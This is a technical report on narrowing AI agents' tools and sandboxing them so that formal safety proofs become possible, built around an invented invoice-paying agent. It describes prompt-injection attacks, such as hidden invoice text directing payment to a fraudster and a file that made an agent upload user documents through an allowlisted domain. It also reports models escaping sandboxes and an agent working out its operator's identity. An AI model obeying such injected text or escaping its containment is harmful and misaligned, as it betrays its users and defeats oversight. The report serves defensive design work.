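# Restricting what an AI agent can do so that its safety can be verified

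## Why guarantees about an agent depend on a model of its surroundings

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a search function, a command line or a form that sends a bank payment. The model only produces text. Software called the harness reads that text, runs the tool it names and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is done.

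An agent's action interface is the complete set of actions it can take on anything outside itself, and the values each action accepts. Its environment is everything outside the agent, including people, that its actions can affect or that can affect it. The interface largely determines how big the environment is. An agent whose only tool adds two numbers has almost no environment. If the same model has a web browser, its environment includes every site it can reach and everyone who reads what it posts there.

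People who deploy agents want to know in advance that certain things will not happen. Testing gives them only partial assurance, because testers can miss things. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. A proof would give stronger assurance, but a proof about how an agent will affect the world has to start from a description of the world, and most of the difficulty lies in that description.

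### An agent that pays invoices

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company's agent pays 200 supplier invoices a month. Of these, 170 are under $2,000 and average $700, and the other 30 are between $2,000 and $6,000 and average $4,000. A normal month costs $239,000, with $119,000 going to the smaller invoices and $120,000 to the larger ones. The account holds $400,000. The company has approved 40 suppliers, and the month has 21 working days, so the agent handles nine or ten invoices a day.

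Outsiders write those invoices, which exposes the agent to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

A fraudster could, for instance, put white text on a white background in a PDF invoice, telling the agent to send the balance to a new account. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found similar attacks on websites, with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that prompt injection is far from solved, partly because stronger models also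 write more complex attacks, even though scores on some benchmarks are close to the maximum.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. He advises designers to concentrate on fixed, non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do. He measures the worst case by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For an invoice agent with an unrestricted payment tool, the worst case is a loss of $400,000.

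### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts that a mathematical guarantee about an AI system must have. The first is an environment model (the paper's term is "world model"), a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. The second is a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen or must always hold. The third is a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, assuming the environment model is right, and produces evidence that other people can inspect. The strongest evidence is a formal proof. The evidence can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

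Under their definition, the environment model should cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should include too much rather than too little. It need not be complete, though. If the specification for the invoice agent is that the account never goes below zero, the model needs to include the balance and whatever changes it, but it can leave out what the suppliers sell.

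Some specifications need hardly any environment model. Anyone can check "no payment to an unlisted supplier" by comparing the payment order with the list. Checking "no money reaches a fraudster" requires knowing who controls the receiving account, which the payment order doesn't show. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about a system's inputs and outputs from specifications about inputs and *outcomes*. Below, a boundary property is a requirement on the actions that leave the interface, and an outcome property is a requirement on what then happens in the world. Most of what people mean by "safe" concerns outcome properties.

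Engineers can write the environment model by hand where they know or control the setting, as they already do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy. Those environments are open, meaning that nobody can list beforehand what is in them or how each part behaves. The invoice agent would enter such an environment if it were given email and a web browser. An email it sends may persuade a clerk to change a supplier's bank details, or an ordinary web request may trigger an unknown fault in a stranger's server. Proving that the agent will cause neither would require a mathematical description of the clerk and the server.

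### The objection that the problem has only moved

In a critique of this paper and a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, Andrew Dickson argued that such descriptions are unattainable for the threats that matter most. He wrote that proofs work on systems of symbols with fully stated rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. He used the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show what verification can deliver. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would not reduce the other 80%.

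Dickson also argued that complete rules would not be enough, because a prover also needs data on the initial state of the world. He read the proposal to verify that a DNA sequence is harmless as requiring a simulation of a virus in a human body over years. In 2022, the leading simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells. A multi-year effort at Google to collect data on the human brain had mapped about one-millionth of one, which took up 1.4 petabytes.

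Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a more general complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Given an environment model, a specification and a verifier, he said, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would still need convincing that the environment model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people put the effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or would not.

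I think later work mostly supports his account of where the difficulty goes, though not his view of whether moving it is worthwhile. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes environment models written as programs that reproduce a declared set of rules exactly. Any remaining error then lies in the specification and in perception, that is, in whether the symbols match the things they stand for. The method applies only to domains that someone can specify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas and Nowroozi, 2026) reviewed work from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans at the level of whole tasks. It identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

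Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that any strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world, and that an environment model at least makes them explicit. They also suggested including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the environment model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a proof that covers *n* steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. For example, if each payment is a step and an agent makes 200 payments a month, the confidence for the month is about 82% when ε is one in a thousand and 99.8% when ε is one in a hundred thousand. Hatfield-Dodds's question still applies, because somebody has to justify the value of ε.

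### Sound is enough, exact is not required

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to both critics. She granted that no environment model represents the world perfectly, but argued that it doesn't have to, so long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning a description that includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more. For example, an environment model that gives a temperature only as below 50 is right whether the true temperature is 12 or 49.

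Let R(s, a) be the set of states that can really follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let E(s, a) be the set that the environment model allows. The model is sound if R(s, a) ⊆ E(s, a) for every state and action. If it is sound, E allows every real sequence of steps, so if the verifier shows that no sequence allowed by E leads from the starting state to a forbidden one, no real sequence does either. But E may also allow disasters that could never occur, so the proof can fail for an agent that is safe.

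Suppose the invoice agent pays each of the month's 200 invoices once, nothing else touches the account, and the specification is again that the balance never goes below zero. An environment model might include only two price ranges, with 170 invoices under $2,000 and 30 of at most $6,000. This model is sound because every real month fits it, but it also allows a month that costs almost $520,000. That is more than the account holds, so the specification can't be proved from this model, even though the normal bill is $239,000. If supplier contracts also capped the month's invoices at $350,000 in total, adding that fact to the model would make the proof possible without predicting any individual invoice.

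Ammann applied the same idea to Dickson's virus. She argued that it would be enough to check, within a tiny patch of membrane, whether any pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in, without simulating a body. If no pairing does, the virus cannot infect a person. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and she acknowledged that building a defence against pathogens on it is too hard with present capabilities.

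People need to be modelled more loosely, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose doing this with nondeterminism. The environment model lists the things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to establish safety for every one of them. This works well for a supplier who may send any invoice text, but badly for the clerk who reads the agent's emails. A model in which the clerk may do anything is sound, but it allows the clerk to wire the money to a thief, so the verifier cannot prove where the money will end up.

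So the dispute is about whether an over-approximation can be tight enough to prove something useful while remaining sound. Critics of Ammann's reply asked how anyone would construct one for human psychology. She had already said that she considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but a good fit for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

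Safeguarded AI, the research programme behind much of this work, has since changed its aims. Funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), it set out in 2024 to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", verified checkers that stand between the AI and the world. ARIA (2025) linked a change of course to frontier models exceeding expectations. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's restated thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and put the emphasis on verification tools. The initial application is cybersecurity, which concerns software, a domain where people write the rules themselves.

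### Taking actions away

One way to deal with an open environment is to describe it better. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment as they go, in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct the model when it doesn't match the environment. The approach studied here instead removes actions from the agent until only a small part of the world still needs to be described.

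Moon and Varshney (2026) make this dependence unusually explicit in *Containment Verification*. They prove properties of the software that turns an AI model's choices into actions, and they let the model choose any action the interface accepts, however foolish or hostile. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how narrow the interface is. An interface with a short list of actions, each accepting only values of a declared type, can support a strong guarantee. If one of the actions is "run any command", the proof guarantees almost nothing, because the model can use that action to do anything the others do.

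Suppose the invoice agent can now only pay the 40 approved suppliers, and the payment software blocks any amount larger than the balance. The proof that the account never goes below zero then depends on the balance being correct and on nobody else drawing on the account. It no longer depends on price ranges or a cap in the contracts. The environment model no longer has to include the stranger's server, because the agent has no browser, or the clerk, because the agent sends no email. Even a successful prompt injection doesn't affect the proof, which already covers every payment the agent could order.

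All this holds only if the agent has no other way to affect anything, and it covers only boundary properties. A hijacked agent could still pay an approved supplier $6,000 for goods that never arrived. The restricted agent could also do less for the company than before, and one has to measure how much useful work it can do through so narrow an interface.

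## Working out what has to be modelled

Removing the invoice agent's browser and email meant that a proof about the company's balance no longer had to model the clerk or the stranger's server. The reason is obvious with one agent and one tool, but a larger agent requires a procedure for deciding which parts of the environment matter. The usual procedure starts from the event that must never happen, traces back every path by which the agent's actions could lead to it, and models only the parts of the environment that affect those paths.

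### From a loss to a set of paths

Safety engineers in aviation use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis to identify unsafe events. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to AI agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then define a possible loss for each value. Next, they ask which system behaviours could cause each loss and decide which losses are worth preventing.

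Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, though nobody has attacked it, mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Because the user values privacy, emails must not contain private details without the user's permission. The agent must also promptly tell everyone attending when it changes an event, because the colleagues value prompt news of changes. Software can't enforce either requirement in that form, so Doshi and colleagues restate them as rules about tool calls. No email may contain data that should be kept from its recipient, and the agent must send one email to each attendee directly after every change.

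In the invoice agent example, the company values its money, so one loss is a payment to a fraudster. The suppliers value being paid on time, so another loss is a late payment. The agent can contribute to the fraud only by paying someone, but it can cause a late payment by doing nothing.

The next step is to find the paths that lead to the loss. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, draws them as a graph in which each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and its requirements. One path starts at a web page the attacker controls, passes through text the agent retrieves and a command the model writes, and ends at a changed system file. Defences go on the arrows they cut. If the invoice agent had email, a fake invoice could cause it to send the clerk a message that leads to new bank details in the supplier list, and then to a payment. Removing the email tool cuts this path. But a fraudster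 can also telephone the clerk, and the agent will later pay the account the clerk entered. A search that started from the hostile text an agent might read would miss the telephone call, which is a good reason to start from the loss.

### States, actions and transitions

To check paths by machine, we model the agent and its environment as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a starting state s₀, a set of actions A and, for each state s and action a, the set E(s, a) of next states that the environment model allows. The agent is safe if no sequence of actions can lead from s₀ to a forbidden state.

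Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, describe an agent's surroundings this way, except that each action has exactly one result. That suits a file system better than a clerk, who may approve a request one day and reject the same request the next. Moon and Varshney allow several possible results and attach a boundary event to each step, which records what actually leaves the interface. If the interface blocks an action, the event is "no effect". This lets them state requirements about the payments that are actually sent, regardless of which payments the agent requested.

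A state of the invoice system might consist of the balance, the supplier list with its account numbers, the orders sent so far and the invoices waiting. An action is one call with all its values, so paying a supplier $700 and paying them $701 are different actions. With 40 suppliers and whole-dollar amounts up to the $400,000 balance, the agent has 16 million possible payments. The clerk also changes the state, for instance by adding a supplier, and the simplest way to model this is to allow such changes between any two of the agent's actions.

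The AI model has no place in the description, since any action may come next in any state.

### Dropping variables that cannot affect the property

Model checking automatically searches a transition system for forbidden states. The main difficulty is the system's size, since *n* yes-or-no variables can give it 2ⁿ states. Cone-of-influence reduction shrinks the system before the search begins.

*Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking* (Biere, Clarke and colleagues, 1999) defines the cone of influence of a property. Each variable *x* has a rule that sets its next value, and dep(*x*) is the set of variables in that rule. The cone is the smallest set that contains every variable in the property and, for each variable *x* in the set, all of dep(*x*). Deleting every other variable, along with its rule, doesn't change whether the property holds, because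 the value of a variable in the cone after each step depends only on the previous values of the variables in its dep, which are also in the cone.

One example is a row of five bits in which each bit after the first copies the previous value of its left-hand neighbour. A model for checking a property of the fourth bit can omit the fifth, but it must include the first three because their values reach the fourth within three steps.

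They also applied the reduction to 20 safety properties across five circuits of a processor that Motorola was designing. The cones kept 150 of 209 memory elements for one circuit, but only 23 of 265 for one property of another. An established model checker, given an hour for each property, finished only one of the 20, the property whose cone kept 23 elements.

The saving therefore varies a lot with the property and with how densely the system is connected. It can be small in software with several threads, where a statement's result may matter in one ordering of the threads but not in another. In *On-the-fly Cone-of-Influence Reduction for Model Checking Concurrent Software*, Telbisz, Bajczi and colleagues present a method that checks during the search whether anything can still use a result. It simplified about 20% of statements on average. The method is conservative about discarding dependencies.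 For example, if a program sets a variable to 1, then to 2, and then reads it, the method counts the 1 as possibly relevant.

A chip's design lists every connection, but nobody has such a list for a company, so whoever models the invoice agent's environment has to identify the dependencies from knowledge of the business. If they leave out a real dependency, they may remove the cause of the harm from the model, and the proof will then succeed when it shouldn't. Each unnecessary dependency they include makes the model larger.

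Suppose the property is again that the account never goes below zero. Its cone contains the balance, the agent's payments and any withdrawals by other people. Invoices influence which payment the agent actually chooses, but the proof allows every choice in every state. The modelled choice therefore depends on nothing, and the cone leaves out the invoices and everyone who might write one. It would have to include them all if the proof relied on the agent choosing well.

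The agent can't affect other people's withdrawals, but they affect whether the balance falls below zero, so deleting them would make the model unsound. If nobody can describe them, the modeller can leave them free, which means letting them take any value at any step.

Clarke et al., in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, describe an earlier method, Robert Kurshan's localization reduction. It first models only the few parts of the system closest to the property in the dependency graph, and lets every other variable take any value. If the checker finds a route to a forbidden state, but the real system couldn't follow that route, the method adds more variables to the model and tries again. Starting small and adding detail is probably the better order for modelling an agent's environment, because the work can stop as soon as the proof succeeds.

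### Fewer actions, fewer reachable states

Suppose someone narrows an agent's interface from a set of actions A to a proper subset A′. The starting state and the environment's response to each remaining action stay the same.

The unrestricted agent can reach every state that the restricted agent can, that is, Reach(A′) ⊆ Reach(A). The restricted agent gets to a state through a sequence of actions from A′ and the environment's responses to them. All those actions are also in A, and the environment can respond in the same way when the unrestricted agent takes them. If Reach(A) contains no forbidden state, then neither does Reach(A′). The same argument applies to whole histories, so it also covers rules about order, such as "no payment before an approval".

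A proof that no sequence of agent actions causes a given harm therefore still holds when actions are removed. As Moon and Varshney write, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." If the company cuts its list from 40 suppliers to 35, nobody has to redo the proof, but adding a tool requires a new one. In practice, the proof often fails for the wide interface, and the failure shows which action to remove. Removing an action also removes its arrows from the dependency graph, which can shrink the model.

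A safety proof for a larger set of actions carries over to a smaller set only if the smaller set contains nothing new. Engineers often replace actions instead of removing them. For example, they might take away a shell, which runs any command, and supply a tool that can only pay invoices. If the payment tool holds bank credentials that the shell could never reach, the agent can spend money it couldn't spend before, so the old proof doesn't apply even though the interface looks much narrower.

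### Where the argument stops

The claim that an agent will prevent a harm, unlike the claim that no sequence of its actions causes the harm, requires a particular course of action to be available. Restricting the agent's actions may remove that option.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a zoo turnstile as an example. The controlling software receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. The zoo wants to keep out anyone who hasn't paid and to let everyone who has paid enter. The software can't make visitors pay, so it keeps non-payers out by locking the barrier.

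If the software loses the lock signal, it can let the first paying visitor in but can't shut the barrier behind them. If it loses the unlock signal instead, the turnstile stays locked, which prevents free entry but also keeps out people who have paid. With both signals, well-written software can admit people who have paid and prevent free entry, because it can lock the barrier again. Other software could still use the same signals to let people in free, by unlocking the barrier and leaving it open.

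The calendar agent has a requirement of each sort. Taking away its email tool would prevent it from leaking anything by email, but attendees would never hear about changes. Doshi and colleagues checked both requirements with Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks when the tools were unrestricted. With restrictions, it found no leaks but still found sequences in which the agent creates an event, moves it and emails the participants without revealing anything private.

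Every restriction needs that second check, because an agent with no actions would pass the first. Biere and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that adding a constraint to a model may leave some states with no next step. If the model gets stuck before the harm can happen, "the harm never happens" is true of the model, but this is little evidence that it is true of the real system. They consider these dead ends easy to detect.

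Restricting the agent can endanger the company by removing protections it has come to rely on. Suppose the agent used to freeze payments to any supplier whose bank details had just changed. Removing the freeze action would not invalidate any proof that the agent never does a particular thing, but it would make the company easier to rob.

The argument also assumed that the environment responds as it did before, but a restriction may change the environment. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) observed that a new system almost always changes its surroundings significantly, so the description has to fit the environment as it will be once the system is running. He named traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a safety assessment based on earlier driving may no longer hold if people get used to autonomous cars and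 drive more aggressively around them.

The same could happen with the invoice agent. Once it refuses to pay anyone who isn't on the list, each refusal leads to a request for the clerk to add someone. A clerk who used to check one new supplier a month may now face ten, with department heads asking why their contractors haven't been paid. The clerk may start approving suppliers without checking them. A fraudster who would previously have been kept off the list could then get onto it, and the reachable states would include some that weren't reachable before the restriction.

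An environment model that lets the clerk do anything covers both hurried and careful clerks. *Alternating Refinement Relations* gives the corresponding rule for components of a larger system. If a component has to meet its specification whatever the environment does, refining the component must not constrain the environment. In the invoice model, narrowing the interface means removing some of the agent's actions and keeping all of the clerk's.

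### Boundary properties and outcome properties

Some properties remain provable when the environment may do anything, and others don't. Jackson explains the difference with a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the control software can only switch the motor and read sensors in the shaft. Two facts connect the motor and sensors to the car's position. As the car rises, the sensor at a floor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and once the motor is off the car rises a further 8 inches. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If either fact is wrong, the car will stop in the wrong place even if the software behaves exactly as designed.

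In this report's terms, "cut the motor when the sensor comes on" is a boundary property and "the car stops at the floor" is an outcome property. The two facts make up the environment model. Jackson's general rule is that the behaviour at the interface and the facts about the environment must together be enough to deduce the outcome.

Jackson and Zave give three conditions that a statement must meet before software can satisfy it without help from the environment, and they serve as a test for boundary properties:

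- It mentions only things that are visible at the interface.
- It restricts only things that the software controls directly.
- It depends only on what has already happened.

The rule "Pay only listed suppliers" passes if the payment software can read the list. "Pay nobody whom the company will later remove from the list" fails because it depends on the future. "Pay no fraudster" fails the first condition. Moon and Varshney set a similar limit. Their method covers requirements on actions, boundary events and the system's recorded state. It excludes truthfulness and manipulation because someone would have to interpret the agent's words.

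For a boundary property, the verifier can leave the environment unconstrained. *Module checking* argues more generally that a correct check of an open system, one whose behaviour depends on its surroundings, has to consider arbitrary environments. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to environment modelling from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would give if they worked. At level 5 there is no environment model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world. For a boundary property, an ordinary check inside the payment software can achieve this, so long as the agent has no other way to act.

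Trying the free environment first makes sense even when an outcome is at stake. Biere and colleagues did this with their processor circuits, letting the inputs from the rest of the machine take any value. A safety property that holds under those conditions also holds in the real machine. Eight of their 20 properties held for as many steps as they checked, and the other 12 failed. Some of those failures may occur only with inputs that the assembled processor never produces. The designers can examine each failure and decide whether modelling the rest of the machine is worth the effort.

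The table applies the distinction to the invoice agent, assuming that all its effects pass through the payment tool.

| Property | Kind | What the environment model must include |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes to a supplier on the list | Boundary | Nothing |
| The agent's payments total at most $400,000 | Boundary | Nothing, because the payment software keeps the total |
| The account never goes below zero | Outcome | The opening balance and everyone else who can draw on the account |
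| No money the agent pays reaches a fraudster | Outcome | How suppliers get onto the list, how their details change and who controls their accounts |

### Listed suppliers and fraudsters

One property to verify might be that every payment goes to a supplier who is on the list when the payment leaves. This property refers to the recipient and the list, so strictly its cone also contains everyone who can edit the list. But the modeller can leave the list free, which means assuming that the clerk or a thief may add or delete anyone at any time. The payment software looks up the recipient and sends the money only if it finds a match. If nobody can change the list between the lookup and the payment, the property holds for every possible list, and the proof needs no model of the clerk, the suppliers or the bank. However, the property does not prevent payments to a thief who gets onto the list.

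With the same free environment, a verifier checking that no money reaches a fraudster finds a counterexample in one step, in which a fraudster is on the list and the agent pays them. To exclude this case, the model has to describe how suppliers get listed. Suppose the clerk adds a supplier only after ringing a number from a public register, and two people have to approve any change of bank details. The proof would then need three facts. First, every account on the list belonged to a genuine supplier when the clerk entered it. Second, bank details change only through the two-person approval, which never lets a fraudster's account through. Third, no supplier turns to fraud or loses control of its account after being listed. If all three hold and the agent pays only listed suppliers, no fraudster gets paid.

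None of these facts is about the agent, and somebody has to justify each of them. Biere and colleagues recommend proving an assumption about one circuit's inputs as a property of the circuit that produces them. They warn against circular reasoning, which would be an easy mistake here. For example, the agent pays a supplier because the supplier is on the list, and the two approvers accept new bank details because the company has been paying that supplier for months without trouble.

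If nobody can prove such a fact, an estimate may have to do. If each listing has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fraudulent, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of the 40 is fraudulent is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. Better checks by the clerk would reduce that figure, but flawless payment software would not.

Sometimes the environment offers no way to secure an outcome. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift can't tell passengers apart, so no software could do this unless someone changed the lift. Similarly, if the invoice agent's payment software receives only a supplier's name and an account number, it can't check who holds the account. A bank service that reported the account holder's name would add a signal at the interface. The software could then enforce the boundary property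 "the account holder's name matches the name on the list".

That is still weaker than "no fraudster is paid". Jackson pointed out that even everyday terms such as "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different people, and "fraudster" is harder to define. A registered company that delivers honestly for ten months and then bills for goods it never sends would pass the name check, the clerk's telephone call and the two-person approval. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether that company counts as a fraudster, and if it does, the environment model has to include deliveries.

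## Sandboxes and restricted tools

The table above is based on the assumption that all the invoice agent's effects pass through its payment tool. Without this assumption, called effect exclusivity, a proof about the tool doesn't guarantee that the company's money is safe. Let *All* be the set of all outside effects the agent can cause, *Tool* the effects it can cause through the tool, and *Safe* the effects the specification allows. A proof about the tool shows that *Tool* ⊆ *Safe*. Concluding that *All* ⊆ *Safe* also requires effect exclusivity, which is *All* ⊆ *Tool*.

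Builders rely on a sandbox, an environment that confines a running program, for that second fact. The design of the tools determines how large *Tool* is and how much of the world somebody has to model.

### How a sandbox confines a program

A running program, or process, has to make a system call to open a file or contact a server. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox controls which of these requests succeed and what they can refer to.

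The simplest layer is a system-call filter. On Linux, a process can load a small program into the kernel that checks each system call and its arguments, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. Child processes inherit the filter. This blocks access to parts of the kernel that the agent never needs, along with any bugs in them. But according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." One reason is that the filter can't read the memory that an argument points to. A request to open a file gives the file's name only as a memory address, so the filter can block opening files altogether but can't block one particular file. The limit is deliberate, because a process could otherwise change the name after the filter had checked it.

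A container gives a process its own view of the file system, the network and the other processes on the machine. The process can't name a file outside that view. However, all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a bug in that kernel affects every container, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. A system called gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the shared kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the added delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the AI model takes to respond.

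A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it its own kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker then has to escape through the virtual machine monitor, the software that simulates the hardware. *SideKernel* (2026) relies on this argument in its design for coding agents. The agent and the host still share the monitor and any folder the host makes visible inside the machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a virtual machine with a shared folder for Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. The user picks the folder, and a compromised agent could damage anything in it.

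These layers control the machine, but the agent may still be able to reach the internet. With a network allowlist, the sandbox can connect only to a proxy outside it, which refuses any domain that isn't listed. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that limits on file access and network access depend on each other. An agent with free network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with free file access can alter the system to get network access.

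An allowlist exposes everything behind each permitted domain. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported a flaw in Cowork. The agent can't work without contacting Anthropic's own servers, so their domain was on the list. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function reachable through the domain. It fixed the flaw by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token.

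Allowing the invoice agent to reach the bank's domain would therefore let it do anything the bank's customers can do online, perhaps including adding payees and applying for loans. Finer rules are possible, but *Sandlock* (2026) compared common sandboxing tools and found that none had built-in rules for the method and path of a web request. Without such rules, a proxy can't let the agent view the account while blocking transfers, as read-only access requires.

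Keeping credentials outside the sandbox limits the access an agent is given. According to Anthropic, when its coding agent Claude Code runs on the web, the agent holds only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch of the code before attaching the real credential. Similarly, the invoice agent's payment software could hold the bank login outside the sandbox.

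### Auditing effect exclusivity

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) bases its guarantees on effect exclusivity. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can interact with the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. In one example, a travel agency's agent has to get a visa for a client. The Airlock holds the client's passport, the agent never receives its contents, and every tool that can send it records the recipient. When a fake message tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock rejects the call without having to recognise the message as an attack.

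Inside the Airlock, the agreed rules provably hold for every agent, including a malicious one. But the parties still have to trust the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do. Because the Airlock isolates the agent, they need to justify that trust only once for the system and can then run any agent inside it.

The evidence that a sandbox is secure usually comes from an audit, in which people read the code and settings and try to break out. A proof would have to cover the kernel or virtual machine monitor, the proxy and the configuration together. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, classifies isolation along three axes: the tools the model can use, its ability to get into the host system, and its access to the network. These axes make a reasonable outline for an audit.

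Anthropic's experience suggests that auditors should spend most of their effort on the newest code. The virtual machine monitors, system-call filters and gVisor it used were dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. Auditors also have to check that the sandbox is running, because by default Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one. A setting makes it stop instead.

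It also matters which code runs inside the sandbox, because any code outside it becomes part of the trusted base. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a guide to its evaluation software, explains that tool calls run in the main process and only the work they start, such as a shell command, runs in the sandbox. The sandbox therefore doesn't contain faults in the tool's own code. Anthropic moved Cowork's control loop and locally installed tools out of the virtual machine for reliability, leaving only code execution inside.

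An agent in a sandbox that blocks outgoing traffic may still learn a lot about its surroundings. AISI cut an agent off from external networks, leaving only internal connections to language models, and asked it to find out where it was running. The agent identified the institute and worked out the operator's full name, partly from domain names in network settings and security certificates. Such information would help an agent trying to influence the operator, even though learning it doesn't break effect exclusivity.

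Anthropic reports that its capable models have occasionally escaped their sandboxes, so an audit of a sandbox has to allow for an agent that looks for gaps. An outside buyer may be unable to do this audit. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them.

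### Typed tools and contracts

If the sandbox works and the invoice agent's only outside connection is to the company's payment software, the next decision is what the agent may send through that connection.

An agent that pays through the bank's website acts through clicks and keystrokes, and no sensible rule about clicks and keystrokes can express "no payment to an unlisted supplier". Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) call this a fuzzy security boundary in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. One remedy they discuss is to check the web requests that the clicks produce, because a request shows what the agent is asking the site to do. Another is to give the agent tools whose actions already have a clear meaning.

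A typed tool is of the second kind. It accepts only values of a declared type, such as a whole number of dollars between 1 and 6,000. The type excludes "all of it" and −50, but the tool also needs a contract to specify when a payment is appropriate and what it changes. *Contract2Tool* (2026) similarly distinguishes a contract from a schema, which describes how to call a tool.

The usual notation, {P} *tool* {Q}, means that if the precondition P holds when the call starts, the postcondition Q holds when it ends. *ToolGate* (2026) gives the example of a tool that lists files, whose precondition is that the current directory exists and whose postcondition is that the result matches the directory's contents.

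*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a payment tool with a contract. The precondition is a positive amount and a valid payment method, and the postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation number. A monitor checks the precondition before the call and blocks the call if the precondition fails. It checks the postcondition when the result comes back and stops the whole run if the postcondition fails, because the contract was wrong about the tool.

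The first check prevents a bad payment, while the second can only detect one after it has been sent. A postcondition about the reply is also weak evidence of what the tool did, since a tool can pay the wrong account and still return a valid confirmation number. He and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs about an agent's plans assume that contracts accurately describe what tools do.

People also make mistakes in the rules. He and colleagues had a language model draft formal rules from each benchmark's written policy, then checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. The three sets of rules contained 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When they later audited their results, they still found rules to correct and others to add.

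Some of these rules cover several tool calls. One rule for an airline agent requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. On its own, that rule would accept a refund of twice the fare, because the doubled amount is still derived from the reservation. If the refund tool took only the reservation number and calculated the refund itself, the agent could not enter a wrong amount.

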